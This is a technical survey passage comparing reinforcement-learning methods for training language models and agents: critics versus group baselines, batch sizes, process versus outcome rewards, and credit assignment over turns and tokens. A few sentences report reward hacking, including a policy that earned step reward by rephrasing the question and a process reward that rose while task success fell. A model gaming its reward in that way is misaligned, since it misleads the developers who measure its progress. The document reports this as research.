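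With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched both PPO variants using 18 to 29% less compute. In mathematics, its best run used batches of 1,024, and larger batches took more compute without improving the score. The critic was therefore worth the compute it used when the budget allowed few attempts. Generating responses took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in the terminal runs, so a critic that reduces the number of attempts can save more compute than it uses.

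### Batch size and learning rate

All the language-model runs in a setting made the same number of updates, so runs with larger batches also trained on more responses. In mathematics, runs with batches of 1,024 used 256 times as many responses as runs with batches of 4. Scores in the same row of the tables are a fair comparison of the two methods, but the rise in scores from row to row doesn't show that larger batches use responses more efficiently.

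Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, measured that separately. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO until it averaged about 77% on two years of the AIME, keeping the hardware the same. In most runs they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size, a common rule for optimisers of the Adam family:

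| Responses per update | Learning rate | Responses needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.0000007 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 0.000001 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 0.0000014 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 (not adjusted) | 205,000 | 16.9 |
| 8,192 | 0.0000028 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 0.000004 | 197,000 | 14.7 |

When the learning rate was adjusted for batch size, the policy learned about equally well from each response at batch sizes from 512 to 8,192. Training finished sooner with larger batches because a GPU generates responses more efficiently when it produces many at once. Doubling the batch size without adjusting the learning rate used 67% more responses and took 42% longer. The response counts are approximate because the policy was tested only at intervals.

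PPO's lead in small batches may be partly due to the choice of learning rate. Wei and colleagues tuned the critic's learning rate but kept the policy's at 0.000001 for every batch size. By the square-root rule, a rate that suits batches of 1,024 is 16 times too high for batches of 4. This may hurt GRPO more than PPO because GRPO's gradient is noisier, so GRPO might have done better in small batches with a lower rate and more updates. However, Li and colleagues did not test the rule on batches smaller than 256.

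They also trained a different model with PPO. As they increased the batch size from 256 to 2,048, the policy's gradients shrank at nearly the rate expected when averaging removes noise, while the critic's hardly shrank. Gradient length is an indirect measure of noise, but if larger batches help a policy more than they help its critic, that is another reason GRPO would catch up as batches grow.

### Why earlier trials disagreed

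Several earlier results depend on how much PPO relied on its critic. DeepSeek's team compared PPO and GRPO on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, and nearly as well at λ = 1. The team chose GRPO because PPO needed tuning and a second network to reach about the same result. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two projects that used PPO at λ = 1 from the start. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found it stable, and the Logic-RL team found it clearly better than GRPO on logic puzzles. A trial of PPO at λ = 0.95 on long responses mostly tests heavy bootstrapping, the setting that did worst in large batches in Wei and colleagues' runs.

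The type of task matters too. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, trained Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on two grid games, online shopping and mathematics. They also tested their own method, EVPO, which switches between the critic and the group average:

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, pushing a box to a target | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake, crossing slippery ice | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
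| WebShop, buying a described product | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

PPO did far better on the three multi-turn tasks, but the methods did about equally well on mathematics, where the policy answers in one turn. The Sokoban runs used batches of 128, and Wei and colleagues also found PPO better at that size on terminal tasks. But Pan and colleagues chose the learning rates by how much PPO improved and used the same rates for GRPO, which probably widened the gap. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also found in *Turn-PPO* that PPO was more stable on WebShop and Sokoban, where GRPO's training often collapsed abruptly.

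De Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Without Critics?* that PPO far outperformed every method without a critic on ordinary control tasks, except on CartPole, a short balancing task. Their result overstates the case against group comparison for language models. They formed each group from eight parallel episodes that could begin in different states, whereas the responses in a language model's group share one prompt. PPO also updated after every 128 steps, while the other methods updated only after whole episodes, so PPO made more updates on long tasks.

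Other trials changed too much besides the baseline to show whether a learned critic works better than group comparison. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on an arithmetic game and tested it on general benchmarks. PPO scored 50.3% on GSM8K and 25.1% on MATH, and GRPO scored 50.8% and 24.7%. DAPO, run without its resampling of uninformative groups, scored 53.3% and 25.4%. DAPO and GRPO use the same group baseline, yet their GSM8K scores differed by five times as much as those of GRPO and PPO. The three methods also averaged the loss over tokens differently, and applied the KL penalty differently or not at all. In comparisons like this, those choices may matter more than the critic.

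VAPO's results are harder to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues. Their α = 0.1 variant was no better than GRPO in batches of 256. VAPO bootstraps even more heavily, yet it beat DAPO in batches of 512, even without its imitation term. VAPO's model was ten times as large and wrote much longer responses. The longer responses may explain the difference, since a critic is generally more useful on longer tasks, but no trial has tested this by varying only response length for a language model.

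### When the better baseline changes during training

The critic may also be harmful early in a run and useful later. Let $P_A$ be the variance of the critic's errors, $P_B$ the variance of the true values across a batch, and $R$ the randomness left in the reward once the true value is known. At λ = 1, the advantages have a variance of $R + P_A$ with the critic as the baseline and $R + P_B$ with the batch average. Pan and colleagues show that the critic's explained variance is

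$$
\mathrm{EV} = \frac{P_B - P_A}{P_B + R}
$$

so it is positive exactly when the critic gives the less noisy advantages.

Suppose $P_B = 0.04$ and $R = 0.21$. The batch average gives a variance of 0.25. A critic with an error variance of 0.01 lowers that to 0.22, while one with an error variance of 0.09 raises it to 0.30. Even a perfect critic would only lower it to 0.21. When the true values are nearly the same throughout the batch, even an accurate critic can reduce the variance only slightly. Explained variance also doesn't detect a constant error, such as predicting 0.2 too high everywhere, although this kind of error too makes the gradient noisier unless the trainer subtracts the average advantage.

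On Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about 150 updates. PPO learned faster when Pan and colleagues used the batch average in place of the critic for the first 50 updates, or when they first trained the critic alone for 200 steps. Wei and colleagues avoided much of this early damage by pretraining their language-model critics. In a trial with an untrained critic, the damage would make PPO look worse.

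EVPO switches at an explained variance of zero, separately for each prompt. Thresholds 0.1 or 0.2 higher or lower did worse. In theory, this never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines, but the trainer has to estimate explained variance from a small group, so it will sometimes choose wrongly. EVPO scored highest on all four tasks, but each score comes from 16 attempts at just 32 test cases. It also trains the critic throughout, even when the critic isn't used, so it needs as much memory as PPO.

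## Whether finer credit improves training at equal compute

Giving every token in a response the same credit makes the update noisy. Finer credit reduces the noise, but it uses compute that could have generated more responses. A fair test therefore has to give both approaches the same total compute.

### The argument from noise

Adding actions to a task increases the total noise in the gradient but not the signal about any one action. For a task with 100 turns and a reward of 0 or 1, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times lower than in a single-turn task. If noise means variance, it would take about 100 times as many attempts to learn as much about one action.

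Small effects are especially hard to detect. Suppose the policy chooses each of two next steps equally often, and its chance of success is close to 50% either way. After $n$ responses with each step, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. An advantage of ten percentage points equals one standard error after 50 responses with each step, while an advantage of one point requires 5,000.

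One argument against finer credit is that a complete response provides evidence about every decision in it, whereas a continuation from an intermediate point, which VinePPO discards after use, provides evidence mainly about that point. Training also needs only an update that raises the reward overall, not an accurate estimate for each token. Zhang accepts that uniform credit works reasonably well for reasoning of up to about 10,000 tokens, because few of those tokens are critical decisions, but conjectures that finer credit becomes worth the extra compute as tasks get longer.

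### Learning step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied whether step rewards make learning easier in principle. Their learner has a fixed set of $n$ responses, each with $H$ steps, that an earlier policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$ wrote. Every step has a true reward, and the rewards in a response add up to a total between 0 and 1. Under process supervision the learner sees each step's reward, and under outcome supervision it sees only the total $R$. In the second case, it can still look for the step rewards that best explain the totals:

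$$
\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{responses}} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\right)^2
$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average reward that $\hat r$ predicts for any policy $\pi$ is wrong by at most a constant times

$$
H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\text{off}}}(s,a)}
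$$

where $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the probability that $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. The coverage $C$ is 8 if the new policy takes some action at most eight times as often as the old one did. It is infinite if the new policy does something the old one never did.

The totals are enough, which is surprising because an error of +0.3 on one step and −0.3 on another leaves the total unchanged. The proof relies on different responses passing through the same state. Suppose two openings lead to the same state and either of two endings can follow. If the errors cancel in all four combinations, both openings must have the same error and both endings the opposite one, so the errors also cancel for a policy that combines them in new proportions.

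Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. The number of extra responses that outcome supervision needs therefore doesn't grow exponentially with $H$, but it can still be enormous. Keeping the bound fixed requires the number of responses, $n$, to grow with $H^3$, so ten times as many steps takes 1,000 times as many responses, and going from 10 steps to 10,000 takes a billion times as many. The real requirement may be much lower, since this is an upper bound.

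The theorem's guarantee is also weaker for language models. When the state is all the text so far, two different openings never lead to the same state, so coverage of single actions becomes coverage of whole responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times as likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times as likely, and the bound requires about 21,000 times as many examples. Process supervision needs the same coverage in the worst case, so the comparison with outcome supervision still holds, but neither has a useful guarantee.

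A further mismatch arises in verified mathematics when the only reward comes from checking the final answer. The true reward of every earlier step is then zero, and seeing those zeros would teach the learner nothing. In practice, people instead score steps by judging their correctness or estimating future success.

### Advantages as step rewards

In their second result, which applies to estimates of future success, Jia and colleagues prove that a trainer can use the advantages of any policy $\mu$ as step rewards without changing which policy is best. In plain text generation, this follows from potential-based shaping with $V^\mu$ as the potential, because the advantages along a response add up to $R - V^\mu(x)$.

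If advantage estimates have mean squared error $\varepsilon$, the resulting policy can fall short of the best one by up to $2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$, plus any loss from imperfect optimisation. $H$ is the number of steps, and $C$ is the coverage, which here compares all possible policies with the data on which the trainer measured the error. With 10 steps, coverage of 4 and a root-mean-square error of 0.01, the bound is 0.4. With 100 steps it is 4, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

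Using the chance of success itself as the step reward can favour a worse policy, even when the estimates are exact. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that maximises this reward falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the reward range. In an invented example, a failed response has chances of success of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 after its three steps, and a successful one has 0.3, 0.4 and 1. The failed response scores higher, with a total of 1.8 against 1.7. If both started from a chance of 0.5, their advantages, which are the changes in that chance at each step, would add up to −0.5 for the failed response and +0.5 for the successful one. Rewarding the chance itself also let Setlur and colleagues' policy earn reward by rephrasing the question.

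The theorem about totals assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the policy collects its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. If a single data distribution would cover every policy under consideration reasonably well, learning from outcomes takes at most about $H$ times as many attempts as a known method needs with step rewards. But they also constructed two-step problems with $d$ parameters that a learner can solve in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ attempts with step rewards, where $\varepsilon$ is now the acceptable shortfall. With outcome rewards alone, the number of attempts grows exponentially in $d$. Process supervision can therefore have a real advantage, though there is nothing in the proof to indicate that mathematics or programming resembles these problems.

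They also found that learning a reward model first and then exploring with it is risky, because a wrong model can keep the policy in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model.

### What a credit estimate measures

An action's estimated credit depends on what the action is compared with. Zhang defines the credit of an action $a$ as the average difference in reward between taking $a$ and taking a reference action $a'$ from the same state, with the same policy and grader from then on. In the running example, the second step leaves a 0.2 chance of success. The policy's average chance before that step is 0.6, so the step's credit relative to that average is −0.4. Relative to an alternative step that leaves a 0.9 chance, its credit is −0.7. The figures would also change if a stronger model wrote the continuations.

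Zhang proves that a trainer can estimate this difference without bias by restoring the exact state and running both actions from it. Re-entering the text may not restore the state exactly, and it doesn't restore files that an agent has changed. Zhang recommends running nominally identical branches several times to measure how much their results differ because of imperfect restoration alone.

Without restoring the state, even a complete record of text, actions and rewards may not reveal whether an action helped or hurt. In Zhang's counterexample, a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions an agent takes, and the agent always earns a reward of 1. The text before the action is always the same. Two different worlds fit this record:

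| Hidden coin | Action taken | Reward | Other action's reward in world A | Other action's reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing action 1 is worth +0.5, while in world B the same choice is worth −0.5. No amount of logged data can distinguish the two worlds, because the data never include what the other action would have earned.

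This problem hardly affects written maths solutions, because the text is nearly the whole state, so the trainer can restart from any point. It matters more for agents whose logs omit part of their environment.

### Why DeepSeek gave up process reward models

DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1 but abandoned them. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) gave three reasons. First, it is hard to define a small step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, a learned process reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training pipeline. The developers still found these models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra computation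 in large-scale reinforcement learning. They didn't report measurements of the benefit against the extra computation, and they noted that their failure didn't prove the approach unworkable.

Later experiments support the concern about reward hacking. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained a process reward model on 10,000 rollouts and used it to train an agent. The process reward kept rising on validation data while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper attributes this to too few rollouts and a policy that had drifted too far from the reward model's training data. Developers can mitigate both problems, so calling hacking inevitable is too strong, although Cheng and colleagues also saw training collapse under process rewards.

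These reasons apply less to methods that sample continuations. A trainer can cut the text at fixed positions without defining a step, and a verifier can score the continuations without a learned reward model. The remaining objection is that sampling the continuations takes extra compute.

### Equal tokens and equal GPU time

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,668 training runs on six small models to test whether finer credit is worth the extra tokens it uses. They fixed the main comparisons in advance. Their main tests of step credit used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and hard MATH problems with numerical answers. Each update used eight responses to each of eight problems. The finer method cut every response at five fixed positions and sampled four continuations from each cut. It then added the change in estimated success across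 each segment to GRPO's usual advantage.

If the segments are equally long, the 20 continuations contain about ten times as many tokens as the response. In practice, they made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the finer method made 50.

After equal numbers of updates, the finer method led by 1.5 percentage points. At equal compute it was far behind. The table shows its accuracy relative to GRPO, averaged over 12 random seeds:

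| Continuations per cut | Equal generated tokens | Equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

The gap is smaller for GPU time because, as with VinePPO, generating continuations takes less time per token than training. The finer method used up its tokens in 0.14 GPU-hours, while GRPO took 0.43. Fewer continuations worked better because sampling noise was already a small part of the update, so extra continuations mostly added compute.

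The result held on three Qwen3 models, where the finer method trailed by 8 to 10 points at equal tokens, and on GSM8K, where it trailed by 9.8 points. With responses of up to 768 tokens instead of 380, the gap was 6.6 points. The smaller gap is consistent with Zhang's conjecture about length, but it is weak evidence about responses of 20,000 tokens.

The budget favours methods that learn quickly, because the finer method stops after about 50 updates. Both methods also used the same learning rate, so 50 updates could move the policy much less than the other method's 584, and a higher rate might narrow the gap. However, in a separate test with ten times the learning rate and equal numbers of updates, adding step credit made no clear difference at a low weight and lowered accuracy by 12.4 points at a high weight.

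The step credit pointed the right way even though training failed. Singh and colleagues compared the part of the update that only step credit can produce with a gradient estimated from separate continuations. Under the high weight, the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 throughout training, yet accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The policy became much more random and moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-weight runs, which suggests over-optimisation. By contrast, credit from the log-ratio of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities had a similarity of about zero, no better than shuffled credit. This log-ratio credit resembles PRIME's reward, but PRIME trains a separate model on verified outcomes, so the test doesn't rule out PRIME.

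VinePPO trained faster than PPO on equal hardware, but PPO also had to train a critic, so this does not contradict these results. SPO-tree did beat GRPO in equal time, but it trains on its continuations instead of discarding them. In Singh and colleagues' pilot runs, reusing samples raised the finer method's accuracy by 7.7 points at equal tokens, about half of the gap in the main study, but lowered GRPO's accuracy by 5.9 points. None of the four step-credit variants they tested beat GRPO, even with equal training time.

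Choosing better problems was a more productive use of compute. A small predictor estimated the success rate on each of 24 candidate prompts from the policy's internal state at the end of the prompt, and training mainly used prompts with estimates near one half. At equal tokens, this raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the same Qwen model and 1.7 points on a smaller one. GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of this method, so the gain was little more than better tuning would provide.

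### When step rewards are cheap

Step rewards that need no continuations are more likely to improve training at equal compute. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) trained models on logic problems with a reward for both the final answer and how well the written reasoning matched a known trace. It varied the weight on the trace from 0 to 1 and kept the total training budget about the same. With no weight on the trace, performance on abductive problems, which ask for the best explanation of some facts, fell below its level before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 was enough to recover it. This favours process rewards, but the paper's main results count an answer as correct only if the reasoning also passes a check. If this experiment used the same measure, the trace reward trained the policy directly on part of the test. Most real problems also have no known trace to match.

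PROGRS, which adjusts the rewards of wrong answers by their step scores, matched DAPO with about half as many responses per problem. But *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that this count doesn't fully cover the compute for the process reward model, which needs an extra pass through the network at each reasoning step. The comparison therefore doesn't show that step scores save compute.

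### How often papers report the cost

Zhang checked the full text of 42 papers that propose credit assignment methods, all published before August 2026:

| What the paper reports | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a method that gives one score per response or task | 40 |
| Test of the credit method with other parts held fixed | 39 |
| Same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 in full, 21 in part |
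| Extra cost of the credit method, as a direct figure | 21 |
| Variation between repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Nearly all of the 42 papers isolate the effect of their credit method, but fewer than half fully match the budgets. Papers on reasoning report repeated training least often, with only one of 15 doing so. The 42 papers are not a random sample, and a missing figure doesn't mean a method fails. But Singh and colleagues expected gains about as large as the differences between random seeds, so a lead of one or two points in a single pair of runs is weak evidence that finer credit helped.

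## Credit in tasks with many turns

Singh and colleagues found finer credit a poor use of compute on short maths answers, but agent tasks are much longer. Zhang cites a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task, where a turn is everything the model writes before the next tool result. A trainer can assign credit to each token, to each turn or to the whole task, and researchers have reported opposite results on whether token-level or turn-level credit works better.

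### What tools change

An agent's context mixes the model's own text with search results, error messages and other text it didn't write. Trainers leave tool output out of the policy's loss because the policy didn't generate those tokens. A critic must still process it, because one search result can change the chance of success more than anything the model wrote.

Much of the environment is also hidden. An agent sees the result of a database query but not the database, and a website may return different pages for the same request. An agent can therefore fail because it made a bad decision or because it lacked information it had no way to get. Zhang notes that most credit methods use only the outcome and don't separate these two causes.

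Restarting an agent partway through a task also takes more work than restarting a maths solution, because the trainer has to restore the agent's files and browser sessions and run the tools again. According to Zhang, AgentPRM, which learns the value of each turn by bootstrapping, needed about an eighth as many samples as a method that labels turns by sampling continuations.

Attempts at the same task also vary widely in length, which makes the delays and outdated attempts of group comparison worse.

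### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, get credit for single turns out of an ordinary group of attempts. Several attempts at one task often reach the same state, such as the same page of search results. Their method, GiGPO, gathers the actions taken there and compares what followed. For an action at turn $t$ of attempt $i$, it calculates the discounted return and subtracts the average over all visits to that state:

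$$
R_t^{(i)} = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k^{(i)}, \qquad A^S_{i,t} = R_t^{(i)} - \operatorname{mean}\{R_{t'}^{(j)} : s_{t'}^{(j)} = s_t^{(i)}\}
$$

The action's full advantage is $A^E_i + \omega A^S_{i,t}$, where $A^E_i$ is the usual group advantage of the whole attempt and ω is 1 in the experiments. A variant divides both parts by their standard deviations.

The paper illustrates this with an online shop. One attempt opens the wrong product from the results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Another clicks through to the next page and fails. With a discount γ of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, the actions on the results page get these advantages:

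| Action | Discounted return | Same-state advantage | Whole-attempt advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right product | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.5 | +0.86 |
| Open the wrong product | 0.73 | +0.19 | +0.5 | +0.69 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.54 | −0.5 | −1.04 |

The order is right, but the policy still becomes more likely to open the wrong product, because the attempt that did so still succeeded. Within a successful attempt, useful actions and detours receive different credit only because of the discount.

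Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a set of household chores described in text, and on WebShop, with groups of eight and three random seeds. These are the success rates, using the version of GiGPO without standard deviations:

| Model and task | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| 1.5B, WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7B, ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
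| 7B, WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

Removing either part of the advantage lowered the scores substantially. Calculating the finer credit added about half a second to a training step of roughly six minutes.

GiGPO depends on states repeating exactly. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states in a group came up more than once, partly because an untrained policy goes in loops. Exact repeats should be rarer in programming, where each attempt edits the files differently. If no state repeats, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. Two attempts that reach the same page can also be in different situations if one has nearly run out of turns.

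### Treating each turn as one action

A critic doesn't need repeated states. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains a critic on whole turns but still updates the policy token by token. In *Turn-PPO*, Li and colleagues treat the turn as the action for both the critic and the policy. They argue that a token-level critic has to learn two very different kinds of transition, because the text usually grows by one token but grows by a whole block after a tool call.

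In Turn-PPO, the critic makes one prediction per turn, at the end of the tool's output, just before the model responds. GAE then runs over turns instead of tokens, and every token in a turn gets the same advantage. This makes λ easier to set. At λ = 0.9, the final reward still has 12% of its weight 20 turns back, but it would have almost none 2,000 tokens back if GAE ran over tokens. Li and colleagues had to keep λ at 1 for token-level PPO. They did not compare Turn-PPO with a λ that adapts to response length, which addresses the same problem.

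The table shows average rewards, which are on different scales for the two tasks:

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, direct answers | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

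Li and colleagues tried to stop GRPO from collapsing in the long-reasoning runs by removing the division by the standard deviation, dropping the KL penalty, or using more prompts with fewer attempts at each. None of these changes worked. They attribute the collapse partly to giving every turn the same advantage. But token-level PPO at λ = 1 didn't collapse, and it uses the critic only as a baseline, so a better baseline may be enough to keep training stable.

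Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO is small on WebShop and clear on Sokoban. Credit assignment may not explain all of this lead, because Turn-PPO also clips whole turns. If each token in a 300-token turn becomes 0.1% more likely, the turn becomes 35% more likely, past the usual limit of 20%. Turn-PPO therefore blocks many more updates, and Li and colleagues attribute its smoother training to this.

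### Judging actions in hindsight

Hindsight methods start from the outcome and work out which actions made it more likely. They use the same identity as the ideal self-teacher. When rewards are 0 or 1, an action's probability among successful attempts divided by its usual probability equals $Q(s,a)/V(s)$.

Suppose the policy takes an action 20% of the time in some state, but 40% of the successes from that state include it. Success is then twice as likely after the action as it is on average from that state. If the average chance of success is 0.3, the chance after the action is 0.6, so the action's advantage is +0.3.

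The difficulty is estimating how likely each action is among successful attempts. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced HCAPO, in which the language model itself reassesses its earlier actions after being shown how the attempt ended. This needs no critic or restarts. Zhang objects that the result is the model's estimate of what would have happened, and that knowing the outcome doesn't distinguish a good action from a lucky one. HCAPO's developers also acknowledge that small models may judge imprecisely and that adding the outcome gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input.

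*GraphHCA* (2026) pools the attempts into a graph of states, estimates how promising each state is from the successful attempts that pass through it, and calculates the ratio from those estimates instead of querying the model. Like GiGPO, it uses only attempts the trainer has already collected.

### Keeping one score for the whole task

Some problems with whole-task credit come from how trainers scale it. Ruan and colleagues found one in SPO, the method they built SPO++ on. SPO centres the advantages so that they average zero over attempts, but then averages the loss over tokens. Suppose a successful attempt of 100 tokens has an advantage of +1 and a failed attempt of 300 tokens has −1. The average over attempts is 0, but the average over tokens is −0.5, so the update mostly pushes probabilities down. SPO++ centres the advantages over tokens instead, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 before scaling.

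On ALFWorld, SPO++ raised the average reward during training by 19 points for a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 16 points for a 2-billion-parameter model. The gain on maths with Python was 2.5 points. The full method changes several things at once, but in a short separate test, the new centring alone raised a combined measure of learning by about 11 points. Ruan and colleagues did not compare SPO++ with a critic or with turn-level credit.

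*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses step rewards only to find better attempts. It briefly trains a copy of the policy on step rewards, lets the copy attempt tasks, and then scores those attempts by their actual outcomes instead of the step rewards. It draws one eighth of the data for each policy update from these attempts, preferring successful ones. This raised the average success rate over ALFWorld and WebShop by 4.9 points with GRPO, 3.6 with GiGPO and 6.6 with PPO. Inaccurate step rewards can waste some of the exploration, but they can't change what the final policy is trained to achieve.

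### Token credit that skips tool output

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, argue for assigning credit to individual tokens. Their method, SAO, has the model attempt each task once and trains on that attempt as soon as it finishes. Because there is no group of attempts to provide a baseline, SAO depends on a good critic.

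SAO runs GAE only over tokens that the model wrote. If $u$ is the last token of one turn and $u'$ is the first token of the next, then

$$
\delta_u = V(s_{u'}) - V(s_u), \qquad \hat A_u = \delta_u + \lambda \hat A_{u'}
$$

Suppose the critic predicts 0.4 just before the end of a search request and 0.7 once the results have arrived. The last token of the request gets a residual of +0.3, and GAE passes most of it back to the rest of the request. Ordinary GAE would also step through every token of the results, so 2,000 tokens would shrink credit from later turns to 14% of its original size at λ = 0.999.

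Skipping the output removes the critic's errors within it, but luck still affects the advantage and has to average out over many attempts. If the search had timed out and the prediction had fallen to 0.2, the same request would have had a residual of −0.2. So Hou and colleagues are only partly right that skipping the output filters out the randomness of the environment.

The rest of SAO is mostly about training the critic. Hou and colleagues pretrain it on a large amount of data and update it twice for every policy update to keep up with the policy. They also freeze its attention layers, because most of its unusually large gradients came from those layers. They adapt λ to length with α = 1.5, which means little bootstrapping. SAO also excludes from training any token whose probability has moved too far since the model generated it, whatever the sign of its advantage. In the maths runs, the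 limits were 0.7 and 6 times the original probability.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with Python, using 128 attempts per update for both SAO and GRPO:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4% | 53.3% |
| GRPO, ordinary clipping | 84.2% | 54.8% |
| GRPO, SAO's clipping | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| SAO, one critic update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
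| SAO, attention layers trained | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| Average of the last eight rewards as baseline | 79.8% | 55.3% |

GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps, and the table gives its last score before the collapse. The new clipping rule accounts for most of the improvement on both tests. With the same clipping, SAO and GRPO were about equal for the first 400 steps, but after that, SAO did better. Using a simple running average of rewards as the baseline hardly improved on the starting model, so training with a single attempt per task needs a good baseline.

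On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the starting model solved 23.0%, GRPO with SAO's clipping solved 27.0%, and SAO solved 29.8%, or 14 more problems than GRPO.

Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token. This shows that SAO works at that scale, but not that it works better than GRPO, because Hou and colleagues don't report a comparison with GRPO for that model.

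### Why the tests of turns and tokens disagree

Hou and colleagues also tried estimating one value per turn. After 400 steps, the better of two turn-level versions scored 87.3% on AIME 2025 and 62.8% on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8% and 66.8% for token-level values. They conclude that token-level values give the critic and the policy a more detailed signal.

The two papers take the value at different points, which could explain why this result appears to contradict Turn-PPO. Turn-PPO's critic predicts the value before the model writes the turn. In the two versions that Hou and colleagues tested, the value comes from the turn's own tokens, either their average or the last one. Suppose a turn raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.7 and the next turn changes nothing. Turn-PPO gives the first turn a credit of +0.3. A value taken from that turn's last token is already about 0.7, so the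 turn gets roughly zero credit. Because this baseline depends on the action being judged, the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The result is good evidence against taking the value from the turn's own tokens, but weak evidence against turn-level credit in general.

Turn-PPO's evidence is also limited because it comes from small models on two fairly simple tasks. Nobody has yet compared its turn-level critic with SAO's token-level one in the same training setup.

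### Starting without a trained critic

SAO's pretrained critic is not public. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Li2SAO*, reproduced the method without it, starting the critic as a copy of the policy and giving it only ten steps of training before the policy began to learn. They call this version LiSAO. They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen models for 500 steps on the same maths problems, either in a single response or with a Python interpreter over as many as 16 turns. These are GRPO's leads over LiSAO, averaged over three years of the AIME:

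| Step | Single response | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +9.9 points | +6.0 points |
| 500 | +1.7 points | −1.4 points |

Bai and colleagues attribute the early gap to the untrained critic. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on single responses and −5 with Python, which means its predictions were far worse than always predicting the average. Explained variance reached zero around step 30 on single responses and around step 36 with Python. With Python, it then rose to 0.4 by step 200, as LiSAO caught up.

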